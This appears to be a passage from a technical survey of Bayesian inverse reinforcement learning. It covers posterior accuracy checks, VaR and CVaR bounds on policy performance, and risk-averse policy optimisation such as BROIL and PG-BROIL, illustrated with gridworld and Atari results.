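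Changing the likelihood introduces a different kind of error, because the method may then sample accurately from the wrong posterior. Comparing Bayesian REX with PolicyWalk, for example, would mostly measure the effect of using rankings instead of demonstrations as evidence. QVIRL's likelihood lets the spread of the rewards stay wide as data accumulate, so repeating the test with a few thousand steps per gridworld instead of 25 would be a harder test of QVIRL. ValueWalk could still supply the reference posterior.

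A Bayesian learner who doesn't know the transition probabilities should be less certain than one who does. ValueWalk can represent this extra uncertainty by sampling the transitions along with the Q-values, so a ValueWalk run with unknown dynamics would be a fair reference for the original AVRIL. The gridworlds would also be a good place to measure the error from using single successors. Their moves are slightly random, so it would be enough to hide the transition probabilities and give QVIRL one recorded successor per action.

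Freezing the features is the hardest approximation to test, because the reference sampler would have to cover every reward that the features cannot represent. On a small grid, this would mean comparing a reward that is linear in a few learned features with one that has a free value in each state.

### How strong is the evidence?

All the direct comparisons come from one group, which developed QVIRL and ValueWalk and adapted AVRIL for the gridworlds. ValueWalk agreed with the older PolicyWalk on a grid of nine states, but neither the QVIRL paper nor the ValueWalk paper reports the same check on 64 states. ValueWalk is probably still a sound reference, since it has a convergence proof for small problems and its coverage is about right, though coverage can't rule out every error.

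Tuning λ and supplying the dynamics both gave AVRIL an advantage. However, supplying the dynamics also changed which state-action pairs enter each term of AVRIL's objective, which changes the effect of a given λ. Some of the sensitivity to λ may therefore come from this adaptation rather than from the original method. Chan and van der Schaar's original gridworld experiment can't show whether it does, because it included no MCMC samples to compare with its maps of the reward's mean and standard deviation.

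QVIRL was tested with a correct model. The demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, the learner knew β, and the prior matched the distribution of the rewards. This is the right way to isolate approximation error, but it doesn't show how accurate posteriors inferred from people would be. Modrák and colleagues make the same point about calibration checks in general, since simulations can't show that real data come from a different process.

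No independent group appears to have repeated the fidelity test. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request, and in the 2026 gridworlds AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. These results agree with the fidelity test, but they come from some of the same researchers.

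The MCMC baseline in the MAVRL paper is the closest thing to outside evidence. On three gridworlds, Baur and colleagues report that MAVRL takes about 5 seconds per training run, compared with about 155 for MCMC, and that its policies earn comparable or higher returns. They did not compare the two posteriors, and higher returns don't imply a better posterior. The optimal policy for the exact posterior mean earns the highest average return over rewards drawn from the posterior, but a policy from an approximate posterior can still beat it on a few hand-designed rewards, especially if the approximation's errors happen to favour them.

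#### Problems too large for a reference

Atari has no long MCMC run to serve as a reference, and ValueWalk is only approximate in Lunar Lander, so researchers use the likelihood of held-out expert actions instead. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) take QVIRL's high score on this measure after a single Lunar Lander demonstration as a sign of better posterior quality.

Better prediction of held-out data does not reliably show that an approximation is closer to the exact posterior. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, give examples in which a worse approximation predicts better. In one, they fitted a correctly specified linear regression to ten data points. The exact posterior was centred slightly away from the true parameters, as it usually is with so few data. Some artificially widened versions put more probability near the true parameters and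 predicted new data better than the exact posterior did.

The effect can be large when the model is wrong. In another regression, the exact posterior gave a slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. The approximation with the best held-out score gave a range from −0.29 to 1.99, so a researcher who chose it could not have told whether the slope was positive. Deshpande and colleagues explain that held-out likelihood measures how close the predictions are to the data-generating process, not how close the approximate posterior is to the exact one.

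QVIRL is particularly likely to score well on this measure because it trains on the averaged probability of the expert's actions. A high score on new actions does not show whether the inferred rewards have the right spread.

Calibration checks could provide better evidence on control tasks. An experimenter would draw a reward function from the prior, train an expert on it, record demonstrations, run QVIRL on them and rank the true reward values among samples from QVIRL's posterior. Repeating this a hundred times would take a hundred reinforcement-learning runs to train the experts, whereas PolicyWalk needs one for every proposal. QVIRL itself takes at most 15 minutes per run outside Atari. The prior would have to stay fixed, but QVIRL currently adjusts it during training in Lunar Lander and Highway. Ranking the likelihood as well would help detect a method that had learned nothing from the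 demonstrations.

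## How well do posterior samples bound a policy's performance?

The checks so far mostly concern the reward of one state at a time, but a user usually has to decide about a whole policy. Brown and colleagues (2020) put the question as follows. Given demonstrations D and a policy π, find a number b(D) such that

Pr( return of π under R* ≥ b(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where R* is the demonstrator's true reward function. With δ = 0.05, the policy's return should be at least b(D) with 95% confidence. Running the policy isn't enough to find out, because the learner can see what the policy does but not how much reward it earns.

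### VaR and CVaR

A natural approach is to compute the policy's return under many rewards from the posterior and look at the low end. Suppose 20 sampled rewards give these returns, in ascending order:

−40, 2, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14

The mean is 6.4. The worst 10% of the samples are the two lowest returns. The value at risk (VaR) at this level is the higher of the two, 2, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is their mean, −19. If the lowest return were −400 instead of −40, the CVaR would fall to −199, but the VaR would still be 2 because it doesn't depend on how low the returns below it are.

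### Bounding the loss by planning for every sample

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to policy loss. They wanted an upper bound because a higher loss means a worse policy. They fixed the sum of the absolute reward weights at 1, since doubling every reward would otherwise double the loss.

1. Sample rewards with a version of PolicyWalk, solving the MDP for each proposal.
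2. For each sampled reward, compute the optimal return and subtract the policy's return.
3. Sort the losses and take one slightly above the 95th percentile.

The margin in step 3 allows for the limited number of samples, but it doesn't protect against a wrong posterior. Their gridworld runs kept 495 samples, of which the 471st in ascending order estimates the 95th percentile. They used the 478th instead, to be 95% confident of not falling below the posterior's true percentile. With 20 independent samples, even the largest loss would exceed the true percentile only 64% of the time. Raising this to 95% takes 59 samples.

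They tested the bounds on 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds with eight types of terrain, where the loss cannot exceed 20. The worst-5% bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases. On average, it exceeded the true loss by 0.94 after one demonstration and by 0.13 after nine. An older bound by Syed and Schapire exceeded the true loss by about 143 after one demonstration, which made it uninformative. It would have taken 23,146 demonstrations for that bound to become as tight as the Bayesian bound was after one.

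This comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because Syed and Schapire's bound has to hold for every reward that is linear in the features, whereas Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. The accuracy of their bounds also depended on β. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the bounds were accurate for values of β up to 10, but at β = 50 they were often lower than the true loss because the learner treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate choices.

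In a driving simulation, the learner saw one demonstration of safe driving and then ranked three policies. One drove safely but preferred the right-hand lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. Their worst-5% losses were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which is the correct order. A simpler bound, based on the largest difference between the policy's and the demonstrator's feature counts, ranked the safe driver last. Lane use differed more than collision counts did, and this bound ignored how plausible it was that the demonstrator cared about lanes.

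### One matrix product for every sample

Linear rewards make evaluation much faster. If R(s) = w·φ(s), the expected return of a policy is w·Φ_π, where Φ_π is the expected sum of features over an episode. Brown and colleagues estimate Φ_π by running the policy 100 times and averaging. They stack the weight vectors sampled by Bayesian REX into a matrix W, with one row per sample. The product WΦ_π contains the policy's expected return under each sampled reward.

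For example, if Φ_π = (10, −5), the weights (0.6, 0.8) give a return of 2 and the weights (0.8, 0.6) give 5. With 9,750 samples and 64 features, computing all the returns takes 624,000 multiplications. The 488th-lowest return is the value at risk (VaR) for the worst 5%.

This shortcut bounds the return but not the policy loss. Bounding the loss would still require the optimal return for each sampled reward. The bound also isn't in game points, because the scale of the weights and features is arbitrary. Brown and Niekum (2019) acknowledge that the scale of the true reward is unknown and recommend the bounds mainly for comparing policies. The Atari experiments therefore test whether the bounds rank policies correctly, but they can't test whether the bounds hold 95% of the time.

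### The idle policy

The table gives Bayesian REX's results for the idle policy and for A and D, the least and most trained of the four partly trained policies.

| Game | D, mean | Idle, mean | A, worst 5% | D, worst 5% | Idle, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 102.5 | 7.9 | 31.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 41.2 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 245.9 | 48.2 | 192.9 | −31.7 |
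| Seaquest | 55.8 | 2,471.6 | 10.8 | 25.3 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 63.8 | 3.8 |

The bounds rank policies A to D correctly in every game except Seaquest, where C and D nearly tie and their true scores are also close. But counting frames would rank the four policies almost as well.

The idle policy is a harder test of the bounds. Its bound is the lowest in three games, as it should be, but it is higher than A's in Breakout and 33 times as high as D's in Seaquest.

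A policy's return is its number of steps times its average reward per step, so its worst-5% return is the number of steps times the 5th percentile of that average. For the idle policy in Beam Rider, this percentile is −0.016, which gives a return of −1,557 over almost 100,000 steps. In Seaquest it is +0.008, which gives +842 over about as many steps. The bound is therefore low for a long idle episode only if at least 5% of the sampled reward functions give idling a negative average reward. If nearly all of them give it a small positive reward, a longer episode raises the bound.

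In Breakout, the idle policy ran for only 7,000 steps. At the same reward per step, an episode of 99,994 steps would have had a bound of about 14, higher than D's. In the 2019 version of the method, which used different features, the idle policy did run that long. Its mean return was 6,256, but its worst-5% return was −135, so the bound correctly indicated a bad policy.

Bounds can also be far too pessimistic. A policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401 points in Breakout, about ten times as many as D, yet its worst-5% return was −370, the lowest of any policy tested in that game. A cautious user relying on that bound would have rejected the best policy available. Brown and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations, none of which scored above 32, never reached the upper rows of bricks, so the posterior couldn't rule out that hitting those rows was bad.

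#### One more ranked demonstration

Brown and colleagues corrected the bounds in both games with very little extra data. In Seaquest, they added one 3,000-step recording of the idle policy, ranked it below the other demonstrations and reran the sampler. The idle policy's worst-5% return fell from 842 to −578. In Breakout, they added a recording of the idle policy at the bottom of the ranking and a recording of the MAP policy at the top. The idle policy's bound fell from 1.0 to −13.5, and the MAP policy's rose from −370 to 289.

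A single comparison can do this because the preference likelihood depends exponentially on the difference in returns. Under the old mean reward in Seaquest, 3,000 idle steps would earn about 74, compared with about 24 for a game like policy A's. The probability of ranking the idle recording lower would be about e⁻⁵⁰, so the new label nearly eliminates rewards of this kind from the posterior.

But the correction requires someone to think of the exploit first. Brown and colleagues tested the corrected posteriors on the same policies they had added to the data, so the results don't show whether those posteriors would detect a different exploit. In Seaquest, the correction left D with a slightly lower bound than B, although D scores higher.

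### Episode length and human players

Comparing episodes of equal length removes the advantage of merely surviving. One of the researchers played Beam Rider in four ways, for 1,000 steps each.

| Behaviour | True score | Worst-5% return |
|---|---|---|
| Playing well | 1,092 | 5.8 |
| Playing badly | 396 | 4.5 |
| Shooting but trying to miss | 176 | 2.4 |
| Seeking enemy bullets without shooting | 0 | 0.8 |

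The order is correct, and episode length can't explain it. The bounds also correctly ranked four ways of driving in Enduro, again with episodes of equal length. The reward therefore reflects something about the quality of play, at least in these two games.

In Space Invaders, the episodes had different lengths, and the ranking was worse. A player who hid behind a barrier scored nothing but survived for 938 steps and had a bound of 39.0, higher than the 25.9 of a player who shot only two columns of aliens and scored 315 points in 728 steps. Over just the first 600 steps of each recording, the three players who had tried to hit aliens ranked highest. Cutting every episode to the same length helps diagnose the problem, but it isn't a general solution, because in many tasks finishing early or surviving longer is part of doing well.

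Equal lengths don't remove every error either. In another Beam Rider test, Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of three policies:

- An agent trained on the true score got 2,135 points and a bound of 19.5.
- A policy trained on the MAP reward got 649 points and a bound of 38.1.
- A policy that dodged between the enemies' lines of fire got 2 points and a bound of 10.2.

The bound revealed the problem with the dodging policy but doubled for a policy with less than a third of the best score. As with language reward models, training favours behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly, and if the other posterior samples share the error, the lower bound rises too. The 2019 results for the same game include a larger example of this problem. The policy trained on the posterior mean reward scored 879 and had a bound of 61.2, while policy D scored 2,619 and had a bound of 9.6.

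Choosing the policy this way can cause problems only when the posterior is wrong. An exact posterior already conditions on all the data, so a 95% bound on a policy's performance stays correct even if someone used the same data to choose that policy.

### What the 95% refers to

In the formula at the start of this section, the true reward R* is fixed and b(D) varies with the demonstrations. A bound taken from a posterior quantile instead holds 95% of the time on average over true rewards drawn from the prior and demonstrations drawn from the assumed model. For a particular true reward, it may hold less often or never.

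Suppose a household robot learns from demonstrations that never involve the rug. In 96% of households nobody minds if the robot drives over it, and in 4% people mind a lot. The robot's prior matches these frequencies. A policy that crosses the rug returns 10 in the first group of households and −100 in the second.

The posterior about the rug is the same as the prior, so the 5th-percentile return is 10. This bound is correct in 96% of households, above the 95% target. In the other 4% it is always wrong, and more demonstrations won't correct it if they give no evidence about the rug. The CVaR for the worst 5% is −78, which reflects the danger but is still higher than the −100 these households would get. A bound guaranteed to hold for every true reward would have to be −100 or lower until the robot had some evidence about the rug.

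Averaging over the prior is often reasonable. A company that sells thousands of robots might care mainly about the overall failure rate. But if 30% of the households in a new market care about the rug, the bound will fail in those households. For an Atari game, it isn't clear what population of reward functions a flat prior over 64 learned features describes.

Brown and colleagues' bounds depend on good features, accurate preferences, and a random walk that explores the posterior quickly. Ignoring correlations between rewards can also make a bound far too high. For ten perfectly correlated, normally distributed rewards, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1, the 5th percentile of the return is −6.4, but treating the rewards as independent gives 4.8.

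### When are there enough demonstrations?

In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) use the bound on policy loss to decide when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations. To make the threshold easier to interpret, they divide the loss by the difference between the optimal policy's return and a random policy's return. If the optimal return is 10, the random return 2 and the robot's return 9.2, the normalised loss is 0.1. The robot stops when the worst-5% bound on the normalised loss falls below a threshold that the user chooses.

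In simulated gridworld and driving tasks, the robot's decisions to stop collecting demonstrations were almost always correct. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a method that held some back to check the learned policy. The rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

Eleven people then taught the robot in two of the environments. In the gridworld, they gave demonstrations in 22% of the states on average with the method, compared with 45% and 64% with two simpler stopping rules. They also rated the method's policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their ratings don't show how often the bound held for the goals they had in mind. The method assumes that the robot and the person describe the world with the same features, and it reruns MCMC as demonstrations arrive.

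The bound can also guide the choice of demonstrations. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it to request demonstrations in the states where the policy may lose the most, and Trinh and colleagues found that such requests reduced the number of states needed by about 13%. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that a large loss from one starting state may come from a bad decision much later, where a demonstration would be more useful. It instead requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about where the policy's choices are wrong.

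That paper also proves an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed before the policy's loss is below ε with posterior probability 1 − δ, assuming that β is known and the environment is finite. In 10 × 10 gridworlds, a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 steps. With five actions, β = 4 and γ = 0.9, the bound for the unweighted rule is about nine trillion. The theorem shows that learning will eventually succeed, but the bound is too loose to help plan how much data to collect. The guarantee also concerns only the posterior, so it would not protect the 4% of households in the rug example.

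### Guarantees without a prior

Some bounds do hold for every true reward within a stated class. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is linear in known features and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They fit the weights by maximum likelihood and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie within a distance of

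C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

of the estimate, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The distance counts an error heavily if the comparisons provide a lot of evidence about it and lightly if they don't. The lowest return that a policy gets from any weights in this region is a lower bound on its true return. The probability now refers to repeated data sets with the same true reward, as in the original statement of the problem.

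These bounds are usually looser, partly because the region must contain the true weights in every direction at once. For a Gaussian estimate with 64 weights, a 95% region extends 9.1 standard deviations in each direction, while a one-sided 95% bound for a single policy extends only 1.6. But the wider region covers every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. If the comparisons provide no information about a feature, only the assumed limit on the size of the weights constrains that feature's weight. In the rug example, this would give the low bound that the 4% need.

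A robot that tests its bound after every demonstration has many chances to stop too early by luck. With a correct model and prior, the posterior remains valid whenever the robot stops, but an ordinary confidence region is valid only for a number of demonstrations fixed in advance. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a confidence region built from comparisons contains the true weights at every step simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. This result also requires a linear reward, so neither guarantee would hold if a feature were missing or the model of people's choices were wrong.

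If people can judge outcomes directly, they can bound a policy's performance without inferring a reward. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) computes such bounds for robot policies from a small number of trial runs. If a policy succeeds in all 20 independent trials, the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower bound of 86% on its success rate with 95% confidence. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such bounds to unseen tasks by accounting for the limited number of tasks sampled and of runs per task. A few trial runs would have settled the Seaquest case, since the idle policy scores zero in every game. But these methods require running the policy and scoring the results, which is often impossible in medicine and other settings where a failed trial could hurt someone.

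## How can a policy be optimised against reward uncertainty?

A low bound can help a user reject a bad policy, but it doesn't provide a better one. Posterior samples can also help find a better policy if the learner trains its policy against many plausible rewards instead of one.

### Three aims

Suppose the posterior consists of three equally likely reward functions. A safe policy returns 5 under each, and a bold policy returns 10, 9 and −2.

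A learner that maximises the mean return picks the bold policy, which averages 5.67. This is equivalent to planning for the mean reward, so it takes a single planning run and does not account for the spread of the posterior.

A learner that plans for the worst case among sampled reward functions picks the safe policy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) uses this approach. It treats the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. If the designer tested a robot only on grass and dirt, the reward for lava remains uncertain under the posterior. Some sampled reward functions give lava a very low reward, so the robot drives around it.

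The worst sample, however, depends on how many samples the learner draws. If a policy's return has a standard normal posterior, the lowest of 20 samples averages −1.9 and the lowest of 2,000 averages −3.4, so a learner that optimises against the worst sample would become more cautious just by running its sampler for longer. The mean of the worst 5% of samples settles at about −2.1 as more are drawn.

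Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a compromise, known as BROIL:

maximise m × (mean return) + (1 − m) × CVaR

Here m is a weight between 0 and 1 (the paper calls it λ), and CVaR is the mean return over the worst share δ of the posterior, such as the worst 5%. With the tail set to the worst third, the safe policy scores 5 whatever m is, and the bold one scores 5.67m − 2(1 − m). The bold policy therefore scores higher when m exceeds about 0.91. The threshold is this high because the bold policy's mean return is only 0.67 above the safe policy's, while its return in the tail is 7 below.

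One reason to prefer CVaR to VaR is that finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

### A linear programme over occupancies

BROIL searches over occupancies instead of policies. The occupancy u(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, if an agent starts in the middle and always steps right, the occupancy for stepping right is 1 in the middle cell and 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9 in the right-hand cell. A policy's return is the sum of u(s,a)R(s,a), so it is linear in the occupancies for every reward.

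The occupancies have to fit the environment. The visits to each state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

Σ_a u(s',a) = p₀(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} p(s'|s,a) u(s,a)

CVaR can also take a linear form. For sampled rewards with probabilities p_i and returns ρ_i,

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − (1/δ) Σ_i p_i max(0, σ − ρ_i) }

For the bold policy, σ = −2 leaves no shortfalls and gives a value of −2. Raising σ to 10 creates shortfalls of 0, 1 and 12, which lowers the value to 10 − 3 × 13/3 = −3. The programme replaces each shortfall with a variable z_i that must be at least 0 and at least σ − ρ_i, which makes the objective and constraints linear in u, σ and z. The standard form in the paper's appendix adds the shortfalls instead of subtracting them, which would leave the programme without a maximum. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability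 u(s,a)/Σ_b u(s,b).

One programme covers all the sampled rewards, which avoids planning for each one separately. Solving it for a 60 × 60 gridworld took 119 seconds on a laptop. But the method requires known transition probabilities and a complete list of states.

#### Hedging at random

The best policy under CVaR may be a random mixture of policies. Suppose one policy returns 10, 9 and −2 under the three rewards, and another returns −2, 9 and 10. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives average returns of 4, 9 and 4, which raises the worst third from −2 to 4. The agent still follows only one policy in any single episode, so this hedge suits a machine that runs thousands of episodes better than a decision someone makes once.

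Brown and colleagues balanced mean return against CVaR, the average return under the worst 1% of 2,000 sampled rewards, in a maintenance problem. A machine ages through four states, and in each the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but has a small chance of a very high cost. A policy optimised only for mean return never replaces parts, while one optimised only for CVaR sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always in the fourth. Policies that weighted both objectives had much higher CVaR than the mean-only policy and only slightly lower mean return.

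### Policy gradients for larger problems

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extend BROIL to continuous states and unknown dynamics. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, uses a policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if they have a positive advantage, meaning that they do better than the policy's average in that state. Each sampled reward i gives its own advantage A_i(s,a). The gradient is the average over recorded trajectories of

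Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) × w_t, with w_t = Σ_i p_i A_i(s_t,a_t) × [ m + ((1 − m)/δ) × 1(v_i ≤ σ*) ]

where v_i is the current policy's return under reward i, and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One training step goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward to estimate each v_i.
3. Find σ*, the best σ in the CVaR formula, by trying each v_i in turn.
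4. Combine the advantages using the weights above and update the policy.

The extra rewards need more computation but no extra experience in the environment. For the bold policy with m = 0.5 and a tail of one third, the term in brackets is 0.5 for the first two rewards and 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 for the third. The update therefore gives the most weight to the reward under which the policy does worst.

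Once the policy improves under that reward, another reward may replace it in the tail, and the gradient changes abruptly. Javed and colleagues report unstable training when m is close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained with m = 0 had worse mean return and worse CVaR than the one trained with m = 0.2. They also tried the entropic risk measure, a smooth alternative to CVaR, with similar results.

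Ties between values of σ may add to the problem. For the bold policy, σ = 9 gives the same CVaR as σ = −2, but with σ = 9 the printed rule would give the second reward full weight in the tail as well. With equally likely samples, a tie occurs whenever the tail holds a whole number of them. Choosing the lowest tied σ avoids this error.

#### Experiments with a known reward distribution

In the navigation task, the robot can cross a grey region or go around it. Each step in the region adds 5 to the reward on average, but has a 5% chance of subtracting 500. The robot cut straight across when m was high, partly avoided the region at m = 0.45, and almost entirely avoided it when m was low.

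#### Experiments with demonstrations

The other tests use Bayesian REX to infer the posterior from a few ranked demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should collect litter and stay out of a grey border, and it learns from three comparisons. In Reacher, a robot arm should reach a target, but an uncertain region sometimes lies in the way during later training and testing. None of the demonstrations enter this region. The table shows averages per episode.

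| Method | TrashBot, litter collected | TrashBot, steps in grey border | Reacher, steps in uncertain region | Reacher, steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Posterior mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

In the Reacher task, the posterior weight on the uncertain region ranges from −1 to 1 with a slightly positive mean, so a policy optimised for the mean reward often enters the region. PG-BROIL avoids it, as intended, and spends about as long at the target as the mean-reward policy does.

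The TrashBot result is harder to interpret. The posterior mean gives roughly equal weight to collecting litter and to staying in the white area where the litter lies. An agent that optimised this reward perfectly should still collect litter, because that adds to its return. The low score from training on the posterior mean therefore suggests that training got stuck on the easy reward for staying in the white area. Many posterior samples penalise the white area, so PG-BROIL couldn't rely on that reward. Part of PG-BROIL's gain may come from an objective that is easier to optimise.

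In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, and no other method scored above 1.7. The reward used three hand-made features, such as whether the agent had landed a punch, so the experiment doesn't test learning from pixels.

The experiments kept only 20 posterior samples, so the worst 5% in TrashBot is a single sample, and the objective is a mixture of the mean and the worst sampled reward. Javed and colleagues report the best value of m for TrashBot (0.8) and Boxing (0.3), which a user who didn't know the true reward couldn't have identified. A separate TrashBot run in the appendix collected 9.2 pieces of litter but spent 2.0 steps in the border, so the figure of 0.1 may be somewhat lucky.

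### Caution with an approximate posterior

A risk-averse policy depends on the tails of the posterior, where approximations are least accurate. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the 100 random gridworlds from the QVIRL paper. For each method, they computed one policy that maximises the mean return and one that maximises the CVaR of the worst 10%, both under the method's own posterior. The table gives each policy's score under the true reward and under ValueWalk's posterior, which serves as the reference. Scores are scaled so that, under the true reward, random play gets 0 and optimal play gets 100.

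| Policy | True reward | Reference posterior, mean | Reference posterior, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With ValueWalk, a cautious policy lowers mean return by 4.4 points and raises return in the worst 10% by 2.2. The gain is small because the policy optimised for the mean already performs almost as well in this tail as any policy can.

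QVIRL had more room to improve but gained only 0.7, while its mean return fell by 16.8 points. Its cautious policy gives up this return to avoid outcomes that aren't especially bad under the reference posterior, and it remains 12.4 points below ValueWalk's. Bajgar and colleagues take this gap as a sign that QVIRL's tails are less accurate than its mean, even though its 90% intervals for single rewards had the right coverage.

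With a cautious policy, AVRIL's worst-10% return rises from −86.3 to 14.0, and its mean return rises too. Under an exact posterior, caution can't raise the mean return, because the policy optimised for the mean reward already has the highest mean return. The increase therefore shows that AVRIL's mean reward is wrong. It also partly addresses the worry about tails, since caution can help even when the posterior is poor. But AVRIL's cautious policy still does much worse than ValueWalk's or QVIRL's policy for the mean reward, so improving the posterior helped far more than adding caution to a bad one.

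Caution doesn't help when nearly all the samples share an error. In Seaquest, a learner that chose policies by their worst-5% return would have picked the idle policy over the four partly trained ones. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, only robustness to the uncertainty that the posterior represents.

A policy can also overfit the reward samples used to train it. Twenty samples of a reward with 64 weights do not vary along at least 44 directions in weight space, so the optimiser cannot account for uncertainty in those directions. Scoring the finished policy on fresh posterior samples would reveal the overfitting, and this takes almost no computation when rewards are linear.

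### Scale and offset

Demonstrations provide little information about the overall level of the return, but CVaR depends on it. Suppose the third reward in the three-reward example gives every policy 20 extra, which leaves the difference between the policies unchanged under each reward. The safe policy then returns 5, 5 and 25, and the bold one 10, 9 and 18. The bold policy now has the higher return in the worst third, 9 against 5, and is preferred at every value of m.

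Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same vector to the features of every trajectory in the training environment leaves their posterior over the weights unchanged. But it changes the returns by a different amount for each sampled reward, so in practice, which samples count as the worst can depend on an arbitrary choice of how to encode the features.

BROIL has a second form that subtracts the demonstrator's return under each sampled reward, which removes the offset. If the demonstrator behaves like the safe policy, the bold policy scores 5, 4 and −7, with or without the extra 20. With this form, the learner guards against doing worse than the demonstrator instead of against low returns.

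The two forms produced different routes in a gridworld test. The single demonstration visited only white cells, which left the penalty for red cells uncertain. With all the weight on the worst 5%, the form that subtracts the demonstrator's return led to a route that avoided every red cell. The other form led to a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the shortcut crossed fewer white cells.

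The scale of each reward function also matters. Doubling the third reward in the original example gives returns of 5, 5 and 10 for the safe policy and 10, 9 and −4 for the bold one, so the safe policy now wins even on the mean. Brown and colleagues set the length of every weight vector to 1. This prevents a few large rewards from dominating, but the result still depends on the units of the features.

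### Does caution lead back to imitation?

If the learner's objective is its own return minus the demonstrator's, copying the demonstrator scores 0 under every sampled reward. Any other policy has to beat 0 in the tail of worst-scoring samples, so a very uncertain and cautious learner will imitate the demonstrator.

Javed and colleagues reply that the learner can still improve where the posterior is confident. Suppose every reward function sampled from the posterior assigns between 0.5 and 1 to a piece of litter, and between −1 and 1 to a step on an unfamiliar floor. Collecting three more pieces than the demonstrator then gains at least 1.5. If this requires two steps on the unfamiliar floor, the worst case is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and a learner that considers only the worst case keeps to the demonstrator's behaviour. This fallback is sensible if the demonstrator is competent, but less so if the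 demonstrations are poor.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a similar pull towards known behaviour without a posterior. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with a given proxy reward on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They fix the scale and offset by giving each reward a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy. The worst case then has a simple formula:

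worst-case return = r G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how much its visits differ from the reference policy's. A policy with G = 1 and χ² = 2 scores 0.46 if r = 0.9, but −0.52 if r = 0.4. The reference policy scores 0, so with the weaker proxy the learner would do better to keep it.

Across tasks such as traffic control and glucose monitoring, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case returns than an earlier method with a similar penalty, but its true returns were only competitive. In a language-model task, it also had a better worst-case return than a reward ensemble. These worst-case comparisons favour the new method because it optimises worst-case return. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has a principled way to choose r.

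One attempt to limit excessive caution allowed only rewards that are linear in known features. This rules out implausible worst cases, but performance declined when the evaluation used features missing from training.

#### Caution at every step

Caution can also accumulate when a planner adjusts each reward along a path separately. Suppose ten rewards are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the worst 5% of outcomes is −2.1 for each reward and −6.5 for their sum. A planner that replaces each reward with its own worst-5% mean calculates a total of −21, as if all ten were certain to be bad together.

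This shortcut is attractive because ordinary planning can use the adjusted rewards. In a small example with one unfamiliar tile, Bajgar and colleagues subtracted two standard deviations, which lowered the value of crossing the tile from 8.0 to 2.7, so the agent took the longer route, worth 5.2. With only one uncertain tile, penalties could not accumulate along the route. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) tested both a variance penalty and a worst-case reward for each state, and in one environment both kept the robot close to its starting point.

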